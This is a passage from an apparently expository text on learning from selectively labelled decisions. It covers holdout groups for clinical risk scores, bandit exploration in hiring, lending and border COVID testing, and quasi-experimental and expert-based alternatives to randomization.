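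In the example, 60% of the held-out women with the dangerous measurements develop pre-eclampsia, so the new score for such women is about 60%. This estimates their risk under ordinary care without the score, not their risk with no treatment at all, since some women in the holdout get aspirin on their doctor's own judgement.

Retraining on scored patients whom doctors left untreated, instead of on a holdout group, brings back the problem of selective labels, because doctors choose those patients partly for reasons that never reach the record. Adjusting for treatment is difficult for a similar reason. A high score may lead to an extra appointment or closer attention as well as a prescription, and hospitals often have no practical way to record all of these responses. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced,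 but acknowledges that this leaves less data to learn from. If a hospital scores every patient, almost no outcomes would keep their full weight.

A holdout can reveal harm that the score causes, but not harm from ordinary care that was already wrong. In the radiotherapy example, held-out patients with fast-growing tumours would still get treatment and would outlive similar patients whom the hospital had scored. But if doctors were refusing ECMO to transplant patients before any model existed, the held-out patients won't get it either, and their survival will be just as poor. To find out whether ECMO would help them, the hospital would have to randomize ECMO.

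### How many people to hold out

A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate, but more people go without the current one. Suppose N people come through between updates and the hospital holds out n of them. Each held-out person bears an average cost c from having no score. The errors in a score trained on n people cost each of the others a/√n. If n is a small share of N, the total cost is approximately

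cn + aN/√n.

Holding out one more person adds c to the first term and takes about aN/(2n^(3/2)) off the second. The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives

n = (aN/2c)^(2/3).

At this size, the errors cost twice as much as the holdout, so the total cost is 3cn. The best holdout size and the total cost therefore both grow as N^(2/3).

If N is one million and a equals c, the best n is 500,000^(2/3), or about 6,300 people. The total cost is about 18,900c, compared with 1,000,000c if nobody had a score. If the population were eight times as large, the holdout would be only four times as large, so each person's chance of being in it would halve. A hospital with 10,000 patients would need to hold out about 290 of them, or nearly 3%.

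The exact size of the holdout group matters little. In the example with a million people, holding out 3,000 too many raises the total cost by about 4%, and holding out 3,000 too few raises it by about 10%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the high side.

Their main assumption is more optimistic than a/√n. It is that the score's average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and that the harm to patients is proportional to the squared error. This is reasonable when doctors treat everyone above a threshold, because a small error changes the decision only for patients near the threshold, for whom the decision matters least. Halving the error therefore halves the number of wrong decisions and makes each one less harmful. If the average harm from errors is b/n per person, the total is cn + bN/n and the best n is √(bN/c), which is only 1,000 for a million people when b equals c.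 The a/√n form fits a weaker version of the assumption, which allows the harm to fall more slowly.

An earlier version of the paper, from 2023, states in its abstract that total cost grows as N^(2/3), and the final version proves this too. But the exponent arises differently because the researchers include drift, meaning that the true risks change over time, so a score becomes less accurate between updates. On a fixed update schedule, drift adds some cost per person however large the holdout is, so the total grows in proportion to N. For the total to grow more slowly, the hospital has to update the score more often as the population grows. In the best plan, the number of updates and the size of each holdout both grow as N^(1/3). The number of people held out over all the updates then grows as N^(2/3), and so do the costs of drift and of limited training data.

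If the hospital never updates the score, or updates it using patients whose care the score influenced, the total cost grows at least in proportion to N. A holdout therefore has a lower total cost if the population is large enough and the hospital can update the score often enough. The proof doesn't establish how large the population must be for a particular hospital.

### The pre-eclampsia plan

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out a plan for a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year. The hospitals would refit ASPRE every five years, so N is 400,000. The calculation assumes that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women they judge to be at highest risk, with or without the score. They cite trial evidence that aspirin lowers a woman's risk by about 37%, but their formula uses 37% as the share of the risk that remains, so the case numbers below are probably somewhat too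 low. The score helps by improving the choice of that 10%, which under existing guidelines includes only about a fifth of the women who go on to develop the condition.

The estimated best holdout size was 12,684 women (90% confidence interval 10,811 to 14,556), or about 3% of the pregnancies. The held-out women would have a 2.35% risk of pre-eclampsia and the others 2.03%, for a total of 8,177 expected cases over five years. On these figures, going without the score would cause about 41 extra cases in the holdout, or about one per 310 women. If nobody had a score, there would be about 9,400 cases in total.

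That last comparison makes the plan look better than it should, because the realistic alternative is an old score or a badly retrained one. The researchers compared the plan with these alternatives only in a separate simulation. There, the old score's cost rose steadily as risks drifted, and the cost of ordinary retraining rose much faster. The holdout plan's cost stayed low except for a brief spike whenever the simulated hospital withheld scores.

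The figure of 12,684 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the researchers did not have the original ASPRE data and used synthetic patients to estimate how accuracy improves as the holdout grows. A second estimation method gave a holdout of 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, a difference of only 13 cases in five years. The plan holds women out late in each five-year period so that the data are fresh. If all of them were held out in the final year, about one in six pregnant women would go without a score that year.

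So far this is only a calculation, and the researchers did not withhold a score from anyone. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) describe holdouts as not yet standard. Many hospitals may not yet be choosing between methods at all, since *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that models in clinical use often lack any strategy for updating.

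### Trials and platform holdouts

A randomized trial of a score also withholds it from some people, as the Dane County court did in its odd-numbered cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test of whether a model is safe to deploy to be a trial that randomizes which caregivers have access to it. But a trial tests one version at one time. Balcarcel and colleagues note that planning, running and publishing a trial can take several years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed. A standing holdout continues for as long as the score is in use and supplies the data for each new version.

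A random holdout can double as a trial, as Chislett and colleagues point out, but the two uses require different group sizes. A trial would need about 33,000 women in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2.35% and a 2.03% risk. Comparing the planned holdout of 12,684 women with the women scored in the same year would give roughly a 60% chance. Planning a later holdout is therefore not a good reason for a hospital to skip the initial trial, but the hospital can use the trial's control group for the score's first update if the data are recent enough.

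Online platforms use long-term holdouts mainly for measurement. A platform keeps a small random share of users on an older version of its product, often for months, to see whether the gains from a series of changes last. The same users stay in the group throughout, so the platform can detect effects that build slowly, such as people losing interest. In a holdout for retraining, fresh, representative cases matter more than keeping the same people. Platforms could run that kind too, with little harm to users. Chislett and colleagues give the example of a social media company that predicts clicks on advertisements, where a missing prediction doesn't harm anyone's well-being. The company also sees within seconds whether someone clicked, while a maternity hospital waits months for its outcome.

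### When a holdout fails

After several years of seeing which women ASPRE flags, a doctor may recognize them without it and give them aspirin even when they are in the holdout. The holdout then shows a low rate of pre-eclampsia for these women, and the refitted score will be low too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not consider this serious if doctors keep giving these women aspirin, because the low rate is then the true risk under ordinary care. But the low score gives doctors a reason to stop, and then the original danger returns. The hospital can instead assign whole groups of doctors to the holdout, so that no doctor treats patients both in and outside it. This helps only if those doctors no longer apply what they learned from the score earlier.

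The method also assumes that scoring some patients does not affect the others. If a clinic has a fixed number of specialist appointments and gives them to patients with high scores, held-out patients will get fewer than they would have without the score. The holdout will then overstate the risk under ordinary care. With an infectious disease, the holdout can understate this risk, because treating high-scoring patients also protects the people around them.

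Rare outcomes need much larger holdouts. The planned ASPRE holdout would contain about 300 cases of pre-eclampsia, but only one or two cases of a condition that affects one woman in 10,000. Small groups are also a problem, as with random loans. A minority that makes up 1% of the women would contribute about three of the 300 cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of research on performative effects, reports that models retrained on the results of earlier models tend to rely increasingly on the majority population. A uniform random holdout keeps the minority's share of the data from shrinking. The hospital could also raise the minority's odds of being held out, but a larger share of its women would then go without the risk score.

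If a new treatment or a change in the population alters the risks a month after a refit, the score stays wrong until the next refit, even with a larger holdout. This drift is a bigger problem for long-term predictions. QRISK3 estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, so patients in its holdout would have to go without scores for ten years before all their outcomes were known, and by then the data would reflect the medicine of a decade earlier. If the risks do not drift at all, the hospital does not need a holdout and should keep its original score.

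## Steering exploration toward uncertain cases

The lenders and hospitals described so far mostly fixed the odds of their random draws in advance. An institution can often learn more efficiently by changing the odds as results come in, to try more of the cases it knows least about. Computer scientists call this the contextual bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying others that might pay better.

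In each round, the decision-maker sees some information about a case (the context), chooses an action and receives a reward. Nobody sees what the other actions would have earned. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always having taken the best decision. If r(x, a) is the average reward of action a in context x, and a* is the best action in that context, the regret after T rounds is

Σ [r(xₜ, aₜ*) − r(xₜ, aₜ)].

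Researchers use regret to compare algorithms in proofs and simulations, but an institution can't calculate its own regret because it doesn't know which action was best. An algorithm that settles on the wrong action and never tries another loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Under a good algorithm, regret grows more and more slowly.

### Three algorithms on one example

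Suppose an employer interviews one applicant a day, and can always choose between a business graduate and a theatre graduate. It has interviewed 100 business graduates and hired 20. It has interviewed 10 theatre graduates and hired one. The degree is the only context, and the reward is 1 if an interview leads to a hire and 0 if not.

The hiring rates so far are 20% and 10%, but the second figure comes from only ten people. Suppose the employer would hire 30% of the theatre graduates it interviewed. If it always interviews from the group with the higher recorded rate, it will never find this out, and it will lose 100 hires over 1,000 days.

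Under ε-greedy with ε at 10%, the employer picks between the two degrees by coin toss on one day in ten and otherwise interviews a business graduate, so the chance of interviewing a theatre graduate is 5% each day. With typical luck, the estimated rate for theatre graduates passes 20% after about ten more interviews, or 200 days, by which time the regret is about 19 hires. From then on the employer mostly interviews theatre graduates, but it still gives 5% of its slots to business graduates and so loses 5 hires per 1,000 days, no matter how much it has learned.

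Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. The employer describes its uncertainty about each hiring rate as a probability distribution. If it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, h hires in n interviews give a beta distribution with parameters h + 1 and n − h + 1. That is Beta(21, 81) for business graduates and Beta(2, 10) for theatre graduates. Each day the employer draws one number from each distribution, interviews someone from the group with the higher number, and updates that group's distribution with the result.

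Nine in ten draws fall between about 14% and 27% for business graduates, and between about 3% and 36% for theatre graduates. The theatre draw is higher on about 32% of days. Exploration tapers off by itself as the employer interviews more theatre graduates. If it had interviewed 100 and hired only 10, theatre graduates would get the slot on under 3% of days. If it had hired 30 of the 100, they would get it on about 95% of days.

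The upper confidence bound method ranks each group by an optimistic estimate of its hiring rate. A simple version uses the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, p + 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the recorded rate and n the number of interviews. This gives 27.8% for business graduates and 28.6% for theatre graduates, so the next interview goes to a theatre graduate. If that interview doesn't lead to a hire, the theatre bound drops to 26.1% and the employer goes back to interviewing business graduates. Their bound falls as their record grows, and after 67 more interviews at the same 20% hiring rate it is below 26.1%, so the employer interviews another theatre graduate. Standard versions also slowly increase the amount added for uncertainty over time, so that the employer never permanently stops interviewing a group.

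This involves no chance, so on any given day one group is certain to get the interview and the other is certain not to. The employer learns about theatre graduates, but it can't use inverse-propensity weights to estimate how a different rule would have performed, because its records contain no usable propensities. It can log usable ones with ε-greedy (5% and 95%) or with Thompson sampling (32% and 68%), provided that with Thompson sampling it calculates them before that day's result changes them.

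Simple averages from an adaptive algorithm's records are too low on the whole. A group that does badly by chance gets fewer interviews, so its low recorded rate tends to persist, while a group that does well by chance gets more interviews and its rate soon comes down. Thompson sampling also causes this bias, but an analyst can correct it using the logged propensities.

### When a refusal teaches nothing

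The employer in the example always interviews somebody, so it always learns something. But a lender can refuse every applicant and stop learning altogether, because a refusal brings neither profit nor information.

If a lender knew each applicant's true chance of repaying, its most profitable rule would be a cut-off, and randomness would only cost it money. But Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show that a lender that starts with a cut-off may never find the best one. They simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid and knows applicants' FICO scores (the standard American credit score) but not how the scores relate to repayment. The bank lends to everyone above some starting score, fits a model to the repayments, and then lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. Starting scores of 650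 or more led to essentially useless rules, even with 10,000 applicants per simulation, while lower ones could lead to nearly optimal rules.

The researchers also prove that retraining never produces the best rule if the starting rule is too strict and each update approves only people the previous rule would have approved. Some standard learning methods update this way whenever the model makes no errors on the lender's own loans, because they change the model only in response to errors. The proof doesn't cover every lender that uses a cut-off, since a fitted model can also predict correctly for scores below the cut-off, as presumably happened with the lenient starting scores.

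As a remedy, Kilbertus and colleagues propose an "exploring policy", which gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. The lender can then use inverse-propensity weights to compare other rules, including more lenient ones. It can keep the cost of exploring low by approving everyone above the best cut-off and only one in n of the rest, since its profit approaches that of the best cut-off as n grows. The researchers note that the policy doesn't strictly require randomization, because approving every nth applicant would also work.

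This analysis leaves out the money a lender loses while it is learning. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, includes that cost but simplifies the rest of the problem. All applicants look alike and have the same unknown chance of repaying, which never changes. Lending breaks even when a share c of loans is repaid. The lender earns 1 − c from a repaid loan, loses c on a default, and values each reward at γ times one that comes an applicant earlier, where γ is slightly below 1. If n is the number of outcomes seen so far and p̂ the estimated chance of repayment, the value of the lender's position is

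V(n, p̂) = max{0, p̂ − c + γ[p̂ · V(after a repayment) + (1 − p̂) · V(after a default)]}.

The zero is the lender's payoff from refusing, and the rest is its expected payoff from making one more loan and then continuing optimally.

Suppose c is 70%, γ is 0.99, and two of the first three borrowers repaid. The estimate is 66.7%, so the next loan loses 0.033 on average. But if that borrower repays, the estimate rises to 75%, and lending to everyone from then on is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. The borrower has a two-thirds chance of repaying, so the loan is well worth making. If 2,000 of 3,000 borrowers had repaid, the estimate would be the same, but one more loan would hardly change it, so the lender should stop.

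Wei proves that the best policy always has this form. The lender stops when its estimate falls to a threshold that starts below c and rises toward it as outcomes accumulate, so the lender is lenient at first and becomes stricter. The policy needs no randomness, because the lender approves everyone until it stops. After that it gets no new information, so it never lends again. An unlucky run of early defaults can therefore shut out a population that would mostly have repaid, even under the policy with the highest expected profit.

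The result depends on discounting. If the lender maximizes its average reward over an endless future without discounting, the best policies leave applicants some chance of approval whatever the record so far, because no finite loss from learning affects that average. Real lenders discount the future, but they can also expect repayment rates to change, a reason to keep exploring that Wei's model omits.

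### A screening algorithm that favours unfamiliar applicants

An employer with dozens of facts about each applicant can't keep a separate count for every combination, so it has to fit a model and work out how uncertain each prediction is. Li, Raymond and Bergman did this in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020; final version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2026), using 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

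Firms commonly train a screening model once and then leave it unchanged. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues compared the company's recruiters with two models that kept learning after their initial training. Both models started as the same logistic regression, which predicted whether an interview would lead to a hire and was fitted to the 2,617 applicants whom recruiters interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The researchers then ran both models on the 39,947 applications that arrived from January 2018 onward.

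The updating model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. After every 100 applications, the researchers added the results for the people it had chosen to its training data and refitted it. The exploring model was updated in the same way but ranked applicants by an upper confidence bound, which was the prediction plus 1.96 times a bonus. The bonus was larger for people whose education, work history and other characteristics were rare in the training data. Each model chose as many people as the recruiters had interviewed.

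| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Updating model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Nobody instructed the exploring model to choose more of them. When the researchers removed its information on race and gender, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the hiring rate fell slightly.

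The researchers also tried a quota that made a conventional model's choices match the make-up of the applicant pool. Only about 10% of those choices would have led to a hire. But the researchers enforced the quota within every 100 applications, so the model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, however strong the candidates were. An employer that met the quota over a year instead might get a considerably higher hiring rate.

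The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because recruiters never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways, the first of which used only applicants whom recruiters had interviewed and whose results were therefore known. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters' choices and compared it with the updating model. Where the two disagreed, 17 to 20% of the updating model's preferred candidates got the job, against 5 to 8% of the imitating model's. This comparison can be unfair to recruiters, who may already have screened out the weakest applicants.

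The figures in the table come from a second method, which covers all applicants. The researchers estimated how likely recruiters were to select each applicant for an interview and used that estimate to weight the known results. Unlike in a designed lottery, these chances were not recorded, so the method works only if the data include everything relevant that recruiters acted on. That is fairly plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly standardized information, although they could see the name of a university where the data had only its rank.

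Finally, the researchers used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. The strictest recruiters did not have the highest hiring rates, as would be expected if recruiters could spot strong candidates in ways the data missed. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either model were more likely to get the job. High scorers on the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers on the updating model were less likely to be.

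This is good evidence that the recruiters were choosing poorly and that a model could find better candidates without reducing diversity. The evidence that exploration helped the model learn is much weaker. Li and colleagues saw no sign of either model learning during the 16 months. One likely reason is that each batch of 100 applications contained only about six interviews, so each update added very little information. The exploring model's estimated hiring rate was a little lower than the other model's overall, and by the end the two rates were about the same.

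The advantage in learning appears only in a simulation, in which the researchers steadily improved one group's hiring prospects through 2018 until every member would have got the job. When that group was Black applicants, the exploring model soon began to choose many more of them. The updating model did so much later, because it interviewed so few Black applicants that it had little data on the change.

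A study of old records can't show how an exploring model would perform in use. The researchers could update a model only with data on people whom both it and the recruiters had selected for interview. In their example, a model selects 50 theatre majors, but recruiters interviewed only 5 of them. If those 5 were typical, the model learns more slowly than it would in use. If they were unusually good, it overestimates theatre majors and selects too many. This matters more for an exploring model, since it favours the kinds of people recruiters seldom interviewed.

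The records also can't show how interviewers would react to a different mix of candidates, or whether other firms would start competing for them. A hiring decision reflects only the company's judgement of quality. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, 296 had job performance ratings. Among those 296, recruiters' preferences did not predict good ratings, but the sample is too small and selective to support strong conclusions.

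### Exploration in use

From 6 August to 1 November 2020, Greece used an exploring system called Eva at all 40 points of entry to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19, because it could test only a fraction of them. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* that in August and September Eva processed about 41,830 household forms a day and Greece tested about 17% of arriving households.

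Eva grouped travellers into types, mainly by country of origin, and used recent tests to estimate how common infection was in each type. Most tests went to the types with the highest estimates. Some went to types with moderate but very uncertain estimates, because infection could rise quickly in a country from which Greece had no recent results. In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta show the tests for one day, when essentially every type got at least a few.

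In the peak season, testing travellers at random would have found an estimated 54% as many infected people as Eva did. Choosing travellers by the published case, death or positivity rates of their home countries would have found between 69% and 80% as many. Eva's advantage over random testing shrank in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them. Random testing would then have found 73% as many.

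These figures show that targeting with fresh data worked well, but they don't isolate the value of exploring. Measuring that value would require comparing Eva with a version that tested only the types with the highest current estimates. That version would have avoided the exploratory tests, and might have done well until infection rose in a country it had stopped testing.

Eva ranked types of traveller by a deterministic score that combined estimated risk with uncertainty. Bastani and colleagues preferred this to Thompson sampling or the usual form of upper confidence bound because they had to explain the tests to ministers and epidemiologists, who might see exploratory tests as wasteful. They could still use inverse-propensity weights to estimate what random testing would have found. Presumably this worked because Eva treated travellers of the same type alike and tested some of almost every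 type, so the share of each type that was tested could serve as the propensity for each of its members. An institution can therefore choose groups with a deterministic score and still draw at random within them.

Bandit algorithms are more common on online platforms, where a bad choice does little harm and the result arrives within seconds. Even there, the long-term value of exploration is hard to measure. Suppose a video service shows little-known videos to half its users and compares that half with the rest. The first half sees worse recommendations at first. If one model learns from everybody's clicks, the other half also benefits from what the exploration discovers, so the difference between the halves reflects the worse recommendations but misses that shared benefit. To measure both, the service would have to train a separate model on each half's data and run the test long enough for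 the models to diverge.

### Delays, small numbers and unequal shares

Eva had its results within 48 hours, while a lender may wait a year or two. Long delays are a particular problem for upper confidence bound, because it repeats the same choice until new results arrive. If the employer in the earlier example learned the result of each interview after 90 days, its two scores would stay at 27.8% and 28.6% for that whole period, and it would interview theatre graduates 90 days in a row. Thompson sampling would choose them on about 29 of those days, because it makes a new draw each time. Eva handled its shorter delay by counting the information it expected from tests still at the laboratory, which lowered the priority of types already being tested. When results take years, an algorithm may update so rarely that fixed odds, reviewed once a year, would probably do almost as well.

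Small numbers limit all of these methods. Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, and some countries sent few people. Eva adjusted the estimates for types with few travellers using the pattern across all types. It also discarded results more than 16 days old because infection rates kept changing. This left less data for each estimate, but it prevented old results from making the estimates look certain and ending exploration too early.

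Some exploration is too dangerous to allow. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that learning from completely random decisions would mean releasing defendants by coin toss. An upper confidence bound can also be incautious in a hospital, because it scores a treatment higher when doctors know less about it. An institution can limit the harm by capping its total losses from exploration or by excluding the riskiest cases, though it then learns nothing directly about the people it excludes.

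Exploration also tends to select people who are rare in the data. In hiring this mostly helps them, since an interview is an opportunity. A loan helps only those who can repay it. At the Greek border, the extra testing was a burden because tested travellers had to isolate until their results came.

Which applicants count as rare depends on which facts the designer includes. More than half of the applicants in the hiring study were Asian, so being Asian was common in the data and the exploring model gave those applicants smaller exploration bonuses. After the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model's inputs, Asian applicants' less common education and work histories made them look more unusual, and their share of the interviews rose from 43% to 63%.

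## What can be learned without adding randomness

Random approvals, holdouts and exploration all give some people a decision that the institution would not otherwise have made. An institution can sometimes learn the same things by asking experts or by using variation that already exists, such as differences between judges, the jump in treatment at a cut-off, or the variety of the people it serves. Each of these alternatives relies on an assumption that may be wrong, instead of on the known probabilities of deliberate randomization.

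### Lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign bail cases to judges by rota or by lot, and some judges release more defendants than others. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so the lenient judge's records show how such people behave after release. Economists call the assignment of judges an instrument, meaning something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome.

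Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The strict judge releases 600 defendants, of whom 90 reoffend before trial. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 150 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the 200 extra releases account for 60 extra reoffenders. About 30% of these borderline defendants therefore reoffend, compared with 15% of those the strict judge releases.

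The court learns much less about the 200 people whom even the lenient judge detains. If none of them would reoffend, the total for all 1,000 defendants is 150, and if all of them would, it is 350, so the overall rate is between 15% and 35%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) derives bounds of this kind and the condition under which a single figure can replace the range. The paper's formula divides the number of extra reoffenders by the number of extra releases, which gives 30% here, and applies the result to all defendants with the same recorded features.

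That is correct only if, among such defendants, the ones the judges disagree about are as risky on average as the rest. In the example, this condition would mean that 75% of the 200 detained defendants would have reoffended. Judges probably disagree most about medium-risk defendants, so the condition will often fail, and Chen and colleagues consider it too strong.

Earlier bail studies by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and others used a method called contraction to answer a narrower question. Contraction starts with the 800 defendants the lenient judge released and has an algorithm pick 200 of them to detain, so that its release rate matches the strict judge's. If 90 of those 200 had reoffended, the remaining 600 would include 60 reoffenders, compared with 90 for the strict judge. The court knows every outcome because all 800 were released. According to Chen and colleagues, algorithms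 outperformed some judges in such tests. But contraction can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge, so it can't show what would happen if the court released people whom all its judges detain.

These comparisons fail if judges who sit at weekends see different kinds of cases. They also fail if lenient judges impose closer supervision, because the defendants they release may then behave better than they would have if a strict judge had released them. Leniency is also hard to measure. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) points out that studies typically involve many decision-makers, which makes each one's measured leniency noisy. A judge with 30 cases may look lenient only because of who happened to come before them. The paper recommends a method that avoids the resulting bias by leaving out a defendant's own case when measuring the judge's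 leniency.

Without differences between decision-makers, the range of possible answers can be too wide to be useful. LendingClub refused 86% of its 2012 applications, so its records alone show only that between 2% and 89% of all applications would have ended in default. But even a wide range can settle some questions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a test of whether an existing algorithm could be the best available compromise between accuracy and equal treatment of groups under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, a better algorithm must exist, whatever the missing outcomes are.

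### Just above and just below a cut-off

A strictly applied cut-off removes differences between decision-makers, but it allows a comparison of people just above and just below it. Suppose a hospital offers a follow-up programme to patients whose predicted risk of readmission is at least 20%. Patients who score 19.9% and 20.1% are practically the same, but only those who score 20.1% get the programme. If 20% of patients just below the cut-off return to hospital and 15% of those just above it do, the programme probably prevents about five readmissions per 100 patients near the cut-off. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

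Comparing patients just above and just below the 20% cutoff assumes that risk changes smoothly with the score, that nothing else changes at 20%, and that staff cannot move chosen patients above the cutoff. If nurses round up the scores of patients they are worried about, the two groups are no longer alike. Even a sound comparison does not show how the programme affects patients with a 60% risk, whom a holdout would include.

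The method is less useful to a lender, because applicants just below the cut-off have no loan to repay. The lender can study how a loan affects later income if it can get income data for applicants on both sides of the cut-off. But it can only estimate repayment below the cut-off by extrapolating from borrowers just above it. If borrowers who score between 660 and 670 are clearly profitable, applicants at 655 probably would be too, so the lender could lower its minimum a little, observe the results and repeat. It would never reach a profitable group at 550 this way if lending to people with scores in between lost money.

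### Using what experts believe

Some people would get the same decision from every decision-maker. New Hampshire, for example, may deny pretrial release to defendants arrested for murder, so no judge's records can show how those defendants would have behaved if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using the experts' agreement to fill in the missing outcomes. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions. When the model gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, they record the outcome the experts evidently expected. They then train the risk model on both the filled-in and observed outcomes.

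The researchers tried this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only investigated referrals have data on whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. Filling in outcomes made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the workers' decisions not to investigate were rarely predictable enough for the method to use. The method helped in a second test, in which the researchers altered the data so that every confident decision not to investigate was right. A model trained only on observed outcomes then did badly on those referrals, and testing it on investigated referrals alone did not reveal the problem. Because the second test assumed the experts were right, it shows only that the method works when they are.

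Most organisations record only one expert's decision per case, so they can't directly observe whether experts agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, infer agreement by measuring how much each expert's past decisions influence a prediction. A confident prediction suggests agreement if it depends on many experts' decisions rather than one expert's. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. If every loan officer refuses people without a credit history, the method will record them all as defaulters.

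Experts may also be judging something different from what the data record. A call worker asks whether a child is in danger, and a visit may be worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to the child's removal from home. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ground(less) Truth* that many common assumptions in research with stand-in outcomes, such as removal, are unlikely to hold in practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues see the difference as partly an advantage, because agreement among workers reveals dangers that removal records miss. But a model trained on both no longer predicts any single outcome, which makes its errors harder to check.

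A hospital can instead ask experts what would have happened to each patient. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest, the patient dies and nobody finds out whether they would have woken up. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after an arrest. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or another fatal event, such as organ failure, had hidden the outcome. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

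The researchers compared models on both groups. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on known outcomes | 0.88 | 0.12 | 41 points |
| Moderately fitted to the experts | 0.88 | 0.23 | 12 points |
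| Strongly fitted to the experts | 0.88 | 0.41 | 5 points |

All three models ranked patients with known outcomes equally well, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have seen no difference between them. But agreeing with the experts made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, and giving each of them a 68% chance of recovery would have produced a Brier score of 0.22, better than that of either model fitted to the experts.

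Nobody can establish which model is right about the other 1,429 patients. The model trained only on known outcomes probably overestimates their chances, since doctors tend to withdraw treatment from patients with the worst prospects. But the experts are doctors too, and if doctors are too pessimistic about some kind of patient, both the withdrawals and the experts' estimates will reflect it. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as outcomes.

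### When varied cases do the exploring

A greedy algorithm always makes the decision that currently looks best, without the deliberate exploration of a bandit algorithm. Suppose a clinic tries each of two drugs once, then always prescribes the one with the higher recorded success rate. Drug A works for 80% of patients and drug B for 50%. There is a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5) that A fails in its one trial and B works. A's recorded success rate is then zero and B's will always be above zero, so the clinic never prescribes A again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) treats such permanent failure as the typical risk when results for one option reveal nothing about the others.

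Differences between patients can prevent this. If A suits patients with high blood pressure and B suits those with low blood pressure, even poor estimates will usually favour each drug for some patients. Both drugs then keep producing results, so the estimates improve. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that with two options and enough variety among patients, a greedy algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

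Patients are varied enough if, however wrong the current estimates are, each option looks best for at least some minimum share of them, and the patients in that share differ from each other in every feature the model uses. The condition fails if an option can look worse for everyone. This can happen when the model includes a constant, which is the part of an option's predicted benefit that is the same for all patients, because a few early failures may push the constant too low. In simulations with a constant, the greedy algorithm did very badly on average because it sometimes permanently stopped choosing a useful option.

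A lender's model almost always needs a constant term, because applicants overall may be good or bad risks. If early defaults push the estimate of that term low enough, the lender refuses everyone from then on, however varied the applicants are.

The proof also assumes that the model has the right form. The lender in the earlier example keeps refusing 90% of applicants although all would repay. Its applicants are varied enough to meet the condition, but retraining still fails because the model has only one adjustable number, which can't fit them all.

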